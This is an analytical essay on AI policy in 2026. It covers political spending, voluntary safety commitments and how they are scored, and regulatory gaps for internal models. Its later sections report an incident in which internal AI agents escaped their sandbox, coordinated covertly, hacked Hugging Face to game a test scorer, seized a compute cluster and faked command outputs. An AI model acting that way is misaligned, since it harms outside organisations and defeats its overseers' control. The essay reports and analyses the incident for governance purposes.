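Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also large donors. As of February, it planned to spend $125 million during the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

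The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic has given that arm $40 million, half in February and half in July. Anthropic (2026) says the money is for public education and policy and cannot be used to influence an election. Such a condition has limited effect if the money lets a group spend more of its other donations on campaigns. Amodei also gave the network $1 million of his own money.

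The two networks fought hardest over one House seat in New York, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which uses federal election records, puts the combined figure a little lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the networks spent in all the primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a defeat for regulation.

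Lehane counts the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI supported, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the campaign against one of the act's authors. The donations were the Brockmans' own, but a legislator weighing OpenAI's endorsements would reasonably take the donations into account.

Across the whole election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, its largest outlay on a competitive race in November, and the candidate lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Such spending is also meant to deter politicians from supporting regulation. Sledge traces the method to the cryptocurrency industry, which built a large fund to punish candidates who favoured regulation. Election results would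 not show whether a legislator had dropped a bill to avoid an $8 million campaign.

In the Bores race, the side that wanted safeguards spent nearly twice as much as the other side. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### Does Anthropic want rules that favour Anthropic?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states such as California. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* connects the attack with Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its opposition to the ten-year freeze. Axios reported in December 2026, in *AI leaders beg*, that Sacks had also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a more serious charge than wokeness. Axios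 had predicted in June that Amodei's proposals would bring new accusations of locking in Anthropic's dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing.

Anthropic's main answer to critics is that the rules it supports exempt small companies. Amodei said in October 2025 that SB 53's revenue threshold protects start-ups, and the June framework also exempts them.

A size threshold spares start-ups but not a developer just large enough to be covered. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and hosts outside evaluators, so a law requiring both would add little work for it, while a newer rival would have to build the whole system. Writing about OpenAI, Stanciuc makes the related point that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

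Some of Anthropic's other requests are harder to explain as self-interest. It opposes a liability shield that would save it money, and its waiting period would delay the use of its own best models. Its foreign policy requests fit the accusation better, because tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) would hold back Chinese competitors. These measures may still be good policy, since a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public. Legislators can deal with the conflict by comparing how much each duty would burden Anthropic with how much it would burden everyone else.

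### Resignations and dissent

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from the labs' own staff. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He left after several incidents in which AI agents had hacked other companies. *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. He and Coxon seem to disagree less about the danger than about whether Anthropic is responding to it adequately.

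By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned too and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports. Robinson's complaint matters for disclosure laws because outsiders learn about a closed lab mainly from reports like the ones he oversaw.

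On 8 October Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. There are good reasons to leave. Safety researchers make a lab's products more reliable and its promises more believable, so their work may speed up the race they fear. Regulators and independent evaluators also need people with their experience.

Someone has to find the faults in unreleased models, and at present that usually requires a job at the company. An employee who stays can warn the board or, in California, report a serious danger to the state with legal protection. If the most worried people all left, the remaining staff would be less likely to do either. Deciding whether to stay would be easier if outsiders had the same access as employees, which is one of the better arguments for embedded evaluators.

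### When companies accept a mandate

Companies most readily support duties they already perform. Many had published safety frameworks before California required them, and OpenAI asked Congress to require monitoring after strengthening its own. Companies also prefer narrow laws. CSIS points out that SB 1047 placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers. The bill met far more industry resistance than SB 53, which covers only developers.

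Amodei and Lehane both attribute their change of position to what newer models can do, but political calculation may also have played a part. By September OpenAI faced laws in three states, public anger over the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of stricter bills, so helping to write a federal law had become more attractive than opposing one.

A company may also accept a legal duty that it will not take on alone, if the law binds its rivals too. Anthropic, for example, wants the law to require a longer waiting period than the one it has adopted voluntarily. A law that required only what the labs already do would therefore require less than at least one of them would accept.

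The companies agree much less about who should be able to stop a model. Anthropic's draft bill leaves that decision to a judge. Lehane wants governments to establish shared standards for when development should "slow or stop", but he does not say in his essay who should have the power to enforce them.

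## Do voluntary commitments change what labs do?

Companies most readily accept laws that require what they already do. Such laws can still be useful, because there are good reasons to doubt that a promise alone would keep companies doing these things.

Pledges are often vague, hard for outsiders to check and easy to withdraw. Keeping a demanding one may also help a company's rivals. Suppose two labs each promise to spend six weeks testing every new model for deception. One keeps the promise, and the other quietly tests each model for only a week. If each trains three models a year, the second lab saves 15 weeks a year, and its customers can't tell the difference. Managers at the first lab will then feel pressure to cut their own tests.

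Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's three-part test of accountability: outsiders must be able to see what a company does, and a competent body must be able to make the company justify it and to impose consequences. A typical pledge meets none of these conditions. Rost compared six ways of governing AI, including court rules on sentencing software and the EU's AI Act, and considers lab pledges the weakest design, though the ratings are one analyst's judgement.

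A company can also keep a promise without changing anything it does, so evidence that it kept the promise doesn't show that the promise had an effect. For example, the law firm Slaughter and May pointed out in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies that made the 2023 White House commitments would have tested their models before release anyway.

### Scoring the White House commitments

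*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on those commitments. It scores 16 companies: the seven that signed in July 2023, the eight that joined that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

The commitments don't define what would count as keeping them, so the researchers turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the text. The promise to protect unreleased weights, for example, became three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. A company got a zero on any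 indicator for which the team found no adequate evidence.

The average score was 52%, according to the published abstract by Wang and colleagues. OpenAI scored highest at 83% (25 of 30 points) and Apple lowest at 13% (four points). Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Palantir gets full marks on this promise in the paper's detailed scores, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero. Some of the zeros may have innocent explanations, since companies have reason not to publish their security arrangements and some signatories hardly develop models.

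Anthropic's score shows how the method works in practice.

| Commitment | Anthropic's points | Reason for any lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | |
| Sharing information | 4 of 4 | |
| Protecting weights | 2 of 3 | Did not specifically say that it limits access to weights |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 of 2 | |
| Labelling AI-generated sound and images | 4 of 4 | |
| Public reporting | 7 of 7 | |
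| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 | No evidence on privacy or on empowering its trust and safety team |
| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | No qualifying research support, training or public education |
| Total | 24 of 30 (80%) | |

Anthropic automatically got the four points for labelling because it made no models that produce sound or images. Excluding that commitment, it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77%. The three points it lost on the commitment about society's greatest challenges have little to do with whether its models are safe. It lost the point on access to weights because its policy described tools for managing access but did not say that they covered weights. One more sentence in the policy could have earned that point.

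Twelve of the 16 companies passed the indicator "advance AI safety research", and only Adobe, Inflection, Palantir and Stability AI failed. This result looks better than it is, because the indicator doesn't measure how much research a company does. Anthropic passed by describing its lines of research, and Amazon by developing and sharing tools for safeguards and safety tests. A lab with three alignment researchers could earn the same point as a lab with three hundred. Companies averaged 55% on the broader promise to research societal risks, which includes this indicator. Wang and colleagues found the wording of that promise so vague that they questioned whether such promises mean anything.

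The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September. The gap probably reflects the kind of company that signed first more than the effect of signing. Six of the first seven belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, by the time of the scoring, and those six had the highest scores of all. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the later group's average. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the most committed companies signed first, or that more time under the pledge improved their conduct.

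The study measured disclosure, and a company may do more or less than it discloses. For example, OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI could still earn credit by truthfully describing a rushed test.

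Wang and colleagues also had no comparison group, because they did not score companies that had made no pledge, or the signatories' conduct before they signed. The pledges raised scores only if similar companies without a pledge would have averaged less than 52%. Some of that 52% may have nothing to do with the pledges, since all 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which any company with a model to sell would want to do anyway.

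Transformer reported a year after the first pledges that Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, an outside project that rates labs' safety work, thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting flaws in their AI products, but excluded ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments name that risk. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

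### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check because each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the deadline as 10 February.

Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments published a safety framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, though xAI's was only a draft. Six published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM summarised its existing practices without covering severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully met the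 commitments.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) examined the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one. The same six companies still had not. Each framework was scored from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria covering how a company finds, measures, reduces and governs risk. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

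These scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Some of the missing practices are simple to adopt. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero on the criterion of having an executive in charge of risk, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

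The frameworks were weakest on measures against loss of control, where alignment research matters most, with a median score of 6%. Anthropic promised to develop an "affirmative case" that its models were safe but did not explain how, while Google DeepMind said it was researching approaches. This lack of detail may reflect the state of the science in 2025, but it also means that a company could fulfil the Seoul promise without committing to any particular alignment work.

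SaferAI scored only the documents, so a careful company with a short framework may do better in practice than its score suggests. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

The deadline in the Seoul promise probably had some effect on whether companies published frameworks. Anthropic's came out eight months before the summit, so the promise can't have caused it, but most of the others followed the summit, several of them from companies that had shown little interest in the idea before. In a rough comparison of five Chinese companies, however, signing seems to have made no difference. 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu signed, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and none of the five had published a framework.

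### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, the same month as the first White House pledges, OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work over four years.

The promise was unclear even though it included a number. The 20% referred to the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, so if the company's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total. It was also unclear whether the team would have 20% of those chips throughout the four years, or 20% of one year's use spread over all four, which would come to 5% a year.

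The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting the promised 20%. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures showing how much compute the team received.

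If these accounts are right, the best-known promise of a set amount of alignment research failed within months, and outsiders found out only because people left and talked. A quarterly statement of the team's share would have revealed the problem much sooner. This is only one case, and it doesn't show how much alignment research OpenAI did overall, because that work continued after the team ended.

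### Missing reports and looser frameworks

A system card is most useful when it is published with the model, because customers and researchers can then judge the risks before the model is widely used. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies justified their decisions with terms they defined themselves, "experimental" and "frontier".

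The clearest failure that Stelling and colleagues describe is xAI's. In its draft framework of February 2025, the company set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. It published no model card at the release, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. In August it issued its final framework without those thresholds. Nobody outside xAI can say whether the model's results prompted the change, but the thresholds did not stop the release.

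Other companies have also loosened their frameworks.

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside teams test its safeguards | It "may" show outside teams unredacted documents |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for automated AI research with an example figure: twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | It will update its safety case through red-teaming and revised threat models | It "may" update the case if monitoring after release makes this necessary |
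| Google DeepMind | Three named councils review decisions | An "appropriate governance function" reviews them |
| Anthropic | It will pause alone if its safeguards fall short | No promise to pause alone |

Some revisions are improvements, such as Google DeepMind's additions to its framework on manipulation, misalignment and internal use. A company should also change a threshold if it learns that the threshold measures the wrong thing. But xAI and Google DeepMind did not clearly justify the changes in the table, so readers cannot easily tell whether those changes corrected mistakes or weakened commitments.

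In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not, and explained its reasons at length. The change came in version 3.0 of its policy. However, in the law firm Freshfields' summary of the Seoul commitments, the promise to hold back a model that is too risky has no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. Anthropic's policy also changes often enough to be hard to follow. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 3.0 onwards.

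Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards because of what its competitors do. In its May 2025 policy, the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones, because its own model would then add little risk. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar clause. Google DeepMind's later framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors already offer, and Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe.

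There is some logic to these clauses. Suppose one lab's safeguards block 99 of every 100 requests for help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 80. Malicious users will go to the rival, so the first lab's stricter safeguards inconvenience its own customers without protecting many people. But if the first lab drops to 80, a third lab that blocks 90 can use the same argument, and the rival no longer looks careless beside its competitors. Each company can truthfully say that it added only a little risk, while protection for everyone falls to the level of the least careful lab, which is how theory predicts self-regulation will fail.

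A company can also behave better than it promised. Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause alone, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model. A framework's wording is therefore an imperfect guide to what a company will do, though it shows what the company is willing to be held to.

### The ratings of 2026

The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The evidence, gathered up to 3 June, came from public documents, research, news reports and a survey of the companies. Each reviewer chose how to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 points and an F zero. The table's scores for the previous edition come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

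| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Grade in July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
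| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | F | No |

The scores of the top three companies hardly changed. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C on a change of 0.03 points, which means very little because the institute had added two indicators since December. The falls of about half a point each at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to dismiss. In the published grades, no company got more than a D+ in existential safety, the institute's category closest to alignment.

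The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it. Three of those companies also lead the table, so a company can weaken or drop its promises and still rank ahead of its competitors.

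The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. Axios makes this point and quotes Mistral's complaint that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. Disclosure also affects the grades. The four companies that did not answer the survey ranked lowest. Companies that care less about safety may be less willing to answer questions about it, or the reviewers may have had less evidence in these four companies' favour.

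Ratings also differ in what they measure. SaferAI scores companies' written safety frameworks, so a company can improve its score by rewriting a document. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework was more explicit about how a model could cause harm. The Future of Life Institute, which also considers research and conduct, puts Google DeepMind well ahead. A company has to change its practices to improve that rating.

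Testing the models themselves avoids some of these problems. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that uses common tricks to get past a model's refusals. The score doesn't depend on a company's promises or its willingness to fill in a survey. But the index covers only finished models and one kind of safeguard, so a lab could do well on it without researching whether its internal models deceive their overseers.

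### Promises that became law

The best evidence for pledges is that the safety framework, which began as a voluntary practice, later became part of the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53. When California's legislature wrote its law, it could look at the existing frameworks and their gaps. Several people told Transformer that this was the point of the White House commitments, which gave policymakers a quick prototype of a possible rule. Wang and colleagues note that the commitments were meant to last only until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

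Early access for government testers has spread in a similar way. In the White House study, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because they had agreed to let federal testers examine their models. Three more companies had made such agreements by May 2026. No federal law requires these agreements, so their spread is a better test of voluntary action than the spread of frameworks. However, the government's growing interest in AI hacking may have made it hard for companies to refuse.

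Smaller companies outside the five leading labs earned the best score on 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria. G42, for example, promised yearly outside audits of its compliance with its framework. Once one company makes such a promise, others find it harder to call it impractical. But a company with less capable models gives up less by making the promise, because it is less likely to have to act on it.

Pledges can also delay a law if legislators believe that companies are already dealing with the problem. The Midas Project warned that companies may benefit from the reputation their promises bring even if they don't keep those promises. Nobody knows whether California would have acted sooner or later without the voluntary frameworks. Even on the favourable reading, the promises mattered largely because governments later made them compulsory, so that reading gives little support for relying on promises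 alone.

Companies have a better record on promises to publish a document by a set date than on promises to spend computing power or to pause. Anyone can check whether a document was published on time, and the other promises cost more to keep.

### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would need figures from inside the labs from before and after a pledge, such as staff time spent on alignment, the share of computing power that safety teams received, and the number of days between the end of testing and release. It would also need a comparison group. Companies that don't sign make a poor one because they differ from signatories in too many other ways, and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

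Comparing different kinds of work within the same company would be better. Suppose a lab promises to expand its tests for deception but says nothing about its tests for hacking ability. Over the next year, as the whole lab grows, computing time rises by 60% for the deception tests and 50% for the hacking tests. The pledge could then explain at most about ten percentage points of the increase, but a study of the deception tests alone would have attributed all 60 to the pledge. Researchers would have to check that the lab had not moved resources from one kind of test to the other, and repeat the comparison across several labs and pledges.

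A government could also build an experiment into a new set of commitments. It might ask every company to make the same ten promises, then choose five at random for each company and have an independent evaluator publish whether the company had kept them. If companies kept the checked promises far more often than the unchecked ones, checking would account for most of the compliance. The companies could not know which promises would be checked before they signed, but the government would have to tell them soon afterward. Otherwise, the threat of a check would affect all ten.

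The longer governments wait, the harder such a study becomes. California and the EU now require some of the same practices, so researchers would have to separate the effect of a promise from the effect of a law. The outside auditors due under the White House Accord could still help if they begin by recording how much safety work each company already does. That would give later researchers the kind of baseline that nobody collected in July 2023.

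## Can a regulator see what happens inside a lab?

Most product law begins when a company offers something for sale. Toy regulators, for example, check what is in the shops and seldom ask what the manufacturer did with its prototypes. A frontier lab, however, is usually the first user of its own strongest models, often with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than customers get. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and cites METR's estimate, in a May 2026 report, that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

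The case for each kind of regulation depends partly on what officials can find out about a lab's internal work. If they learn about internal models only from the company, a disclosure law's effectiveness depends on how candid the company is. A speed limit on automated AI research would be especially hard to enforce, because a lab could break it without releasing anything.

### Three gaps in the rules

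Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that would put the Department of Energy in charge of testing. They found the same three gaps in all four.

Both SB 53 and RAISE leave it unclear when internal use becomes "extensive" enough to require a risk review. If 40 engineers try a new model, then 400 rely on it daily, and then it runs experiments overnight with nobody watching, the company decides which of these steps counts as extensive use. The Risk Evaluation Act defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access, so its ban on unapproved deployment could never apply to a purely internal model.

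**One-off assessments can miss gradual changes.** A product on sale has versions, and customers complain if it changes too often. An internal model can change every day as staff train it on the company's own code, connect it to new tools or combine it with other models. If such changes let it complete 1% more work each working day than the day before, it would complete about 80% more after 60 working days, although no single change looked important. Under the EU's Code and both state laws, the company itself judges when a change is big enough to matter.

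Before the Department of Energy could demand anything under the Risk Evaluation Act, it would have to know that a developer had trained a model large enough for the Act to cover, and it might have no way to find out. Kwon and Casper think a company could keep a model internal and ignore the Act for years unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model. This is less of a problem for well-known developers like OpenAI or Google than for obscure ones, but even at a well-known lab, officials may not know which models exist.

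### Does the EU's AI Act cover internal use?

The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model combined with the software and tools that let it do things. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service in the EU, which by definition includes supplying it "for own use". The Act therefore seems to cover an agent that only the company's staff use. But the duties in Article 55 concern models, and the Act covers general-purpose models only once a company places them on the market.

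Pistillo published a chapter on this question in December 2025 and a revised version in May 2026. The revised version's most persuasive argument that the Act covers internal models relies on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under Recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service counts as having placed the model on the market. A model can hardly automate research without tools, computing power and access to code, so nearly every internal model that does useful work would be part of a system. Kwon and Casper, who drew on the 2025 version, reached much the same conclusion.

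Companies have a counterargument in the same recital, in a passage that Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. Under this passage, the duties on models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that do not affect people's rights and are not essential for providing a product or service to others. A lab could argue that the model is not essential because its researchers worked without it last year. The Commission could answer that the lab's next product comes out of this process. Neither side can rely on the recital alone, because EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them.

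The Act also exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo interprets this phrase using EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions differently from research aimed at a product. On that reading, the exemption would cover a small model that alignment researchers deliberately train to deceive so that they can study deception, but not a model that makes the next product cheaper to train. The distinction is still unclear, because pure science can be done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and a new learning method may be both a scientific discovery and the basis of next year's product.

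A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo argues that this exemption ends when the company first uses the model internally, but how much activity it covers before then is uncertain.

Whether the Act applies also depends on where the model and its output are used. A lab might let only its American staff use the model, on American servers. The Act could still apply if staff in the EU used the model's output, for example if a team in Paris built on research that the model had done in California.

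### A model that never leaves the company

On 1 February 2027, a hypothetical lab finishes a model well above every compute threshold. Until 31 July, engineers in its California and New York offices use the model to write training code, run experiments and interpret the results. The lab then replaces it with the successor it helped to build. No customer uses the model, and nothing goes visibly wrong. The table assumes that Congress has passed the Risk Evaluation Act as introduced.

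| Rules | What the regulator receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | About 1 May and 1 August, or on a schedule the lab chooses |
| RAISE Act | The lab's registration, which need not mention the model, and similar summaries | Registration before the lab operates in New York; summaries every three months unless the state agrees otherwise |
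| EU rules, if internal use counts as placing on the market | A full model report, including test results | Arguably by the first day of internal use |
| EU rules, if it does not | The lab's general safety framework, and perhaps hints in reports on other models | No date linked to this model |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Code, training data and weights | Only after the Department of Energy asks |

The two states would learn something, but perhaps not much, because they require summaries rather than the underlying data. An official might read that the lab considers the risk low without learning how many tests it ran. A lab would also have little to summarise if it did little assessment. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that companies have a reason to skip risk assessments or do them less rigorously if only an assessment triggers a report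 and the law sets no minimum for assessments. By 1 May the model would already have spent three months working on its successor.

The outcome in Europe depends almost entirely on the legal dispute over whether Recital 97 brings the model under the EU AI Act. If it does, the AI Office could receive more detail than either state, and sooner. Kwon and Casper expect less, because they read the Code as requiring the detailed report only for models that go on the market in the ordinary sense. The Risk Evaluation Act would give officials the deepest access, but they might never learn that there was anything to request.

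### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

An incident involving an unreleased model soon tested these rules. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an internal research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never intended to release. During tests of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards, agents running on the model escaped the environment meant to isolate them. They shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test. They later took administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the Hugging Face attack the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own.

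| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a first message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage |
| 8 July | After staff rebuild the affected service, agents set up a new message board |
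| 10–12 July | Agents find a way into Hugging Face and widen their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The alert of 19 July came about seven weeks after the internal team's observation. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. A regulator relying on them for information could not have known either. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

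Outsiders learned more because OpenAI let some of them in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist found in six days of work at OpenAI. According to a summary published the next day under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and the internal model for most of the rest.

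The investigators took no payment, and OpenAI made no unmarked redactions that were important to their conclusions. But their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the company's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems or how well it had responded. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, so it covered neither the warning signs in May nor the agents' takeover of OpenAI's cluster on 19 July. A regulator would want to know about all of these.

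### Which reporting duties applied?

Only one of the three American state laws, SB 53, was in force. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

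Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar view in July, though less firmly. The attack caused neither injuries nor enormous damage, so only the law's item on deception could apply. The exception for tests that provoke deception arguably did not help OpenAI, because it had designed its test to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena thought it would be hardest to establish a materially greater catastrophic risk, because the harm was so limited.

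In July, it was hard to judge whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Greenblatt later reported that agents had deliberately faked the recorded results of commands in more than 7% of the transcripts. Greenblatt also reported that the fakes the investigators saw were easy-to-notice tests, and that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. California's 15-day reporting deadline, counted from that date, would have expired on 4 August, about three weeks before Greenblatt's evidence was public. A company has to believe an incident qualifies before it files a report. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting should produce the information officials need to judge an incident, instead of requiring the company to have it first.

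California might not have learned much from a report anyway. The relevant section of SB 53, reproduced by Counsel Stack, calls for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. None of these details would have shown when OpenAI's staff first noticed a problem.

New York's and Illinois's laws define critical incidents the same way, so their shorter deadlines would have made no difference. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local he believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

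European law may have required more. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* considers the attack reportable under the Act, but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. But the duty to report may not have covered the model chiefly responsible, which was never on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. If GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for 5% of the activity, was on the EU market at the time, the duty could have applied because of its involvement, though it would be odd for a regulator's right to know to depend on so small a share. OpenAI could also argue that its agents were still being tested and so fell under the exemption for work before a model's first use.

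Two other cases show how much the EU system depends on the company. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, found that OpenAI's agents had used the wiki for two months and left about 18,000 posts there. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

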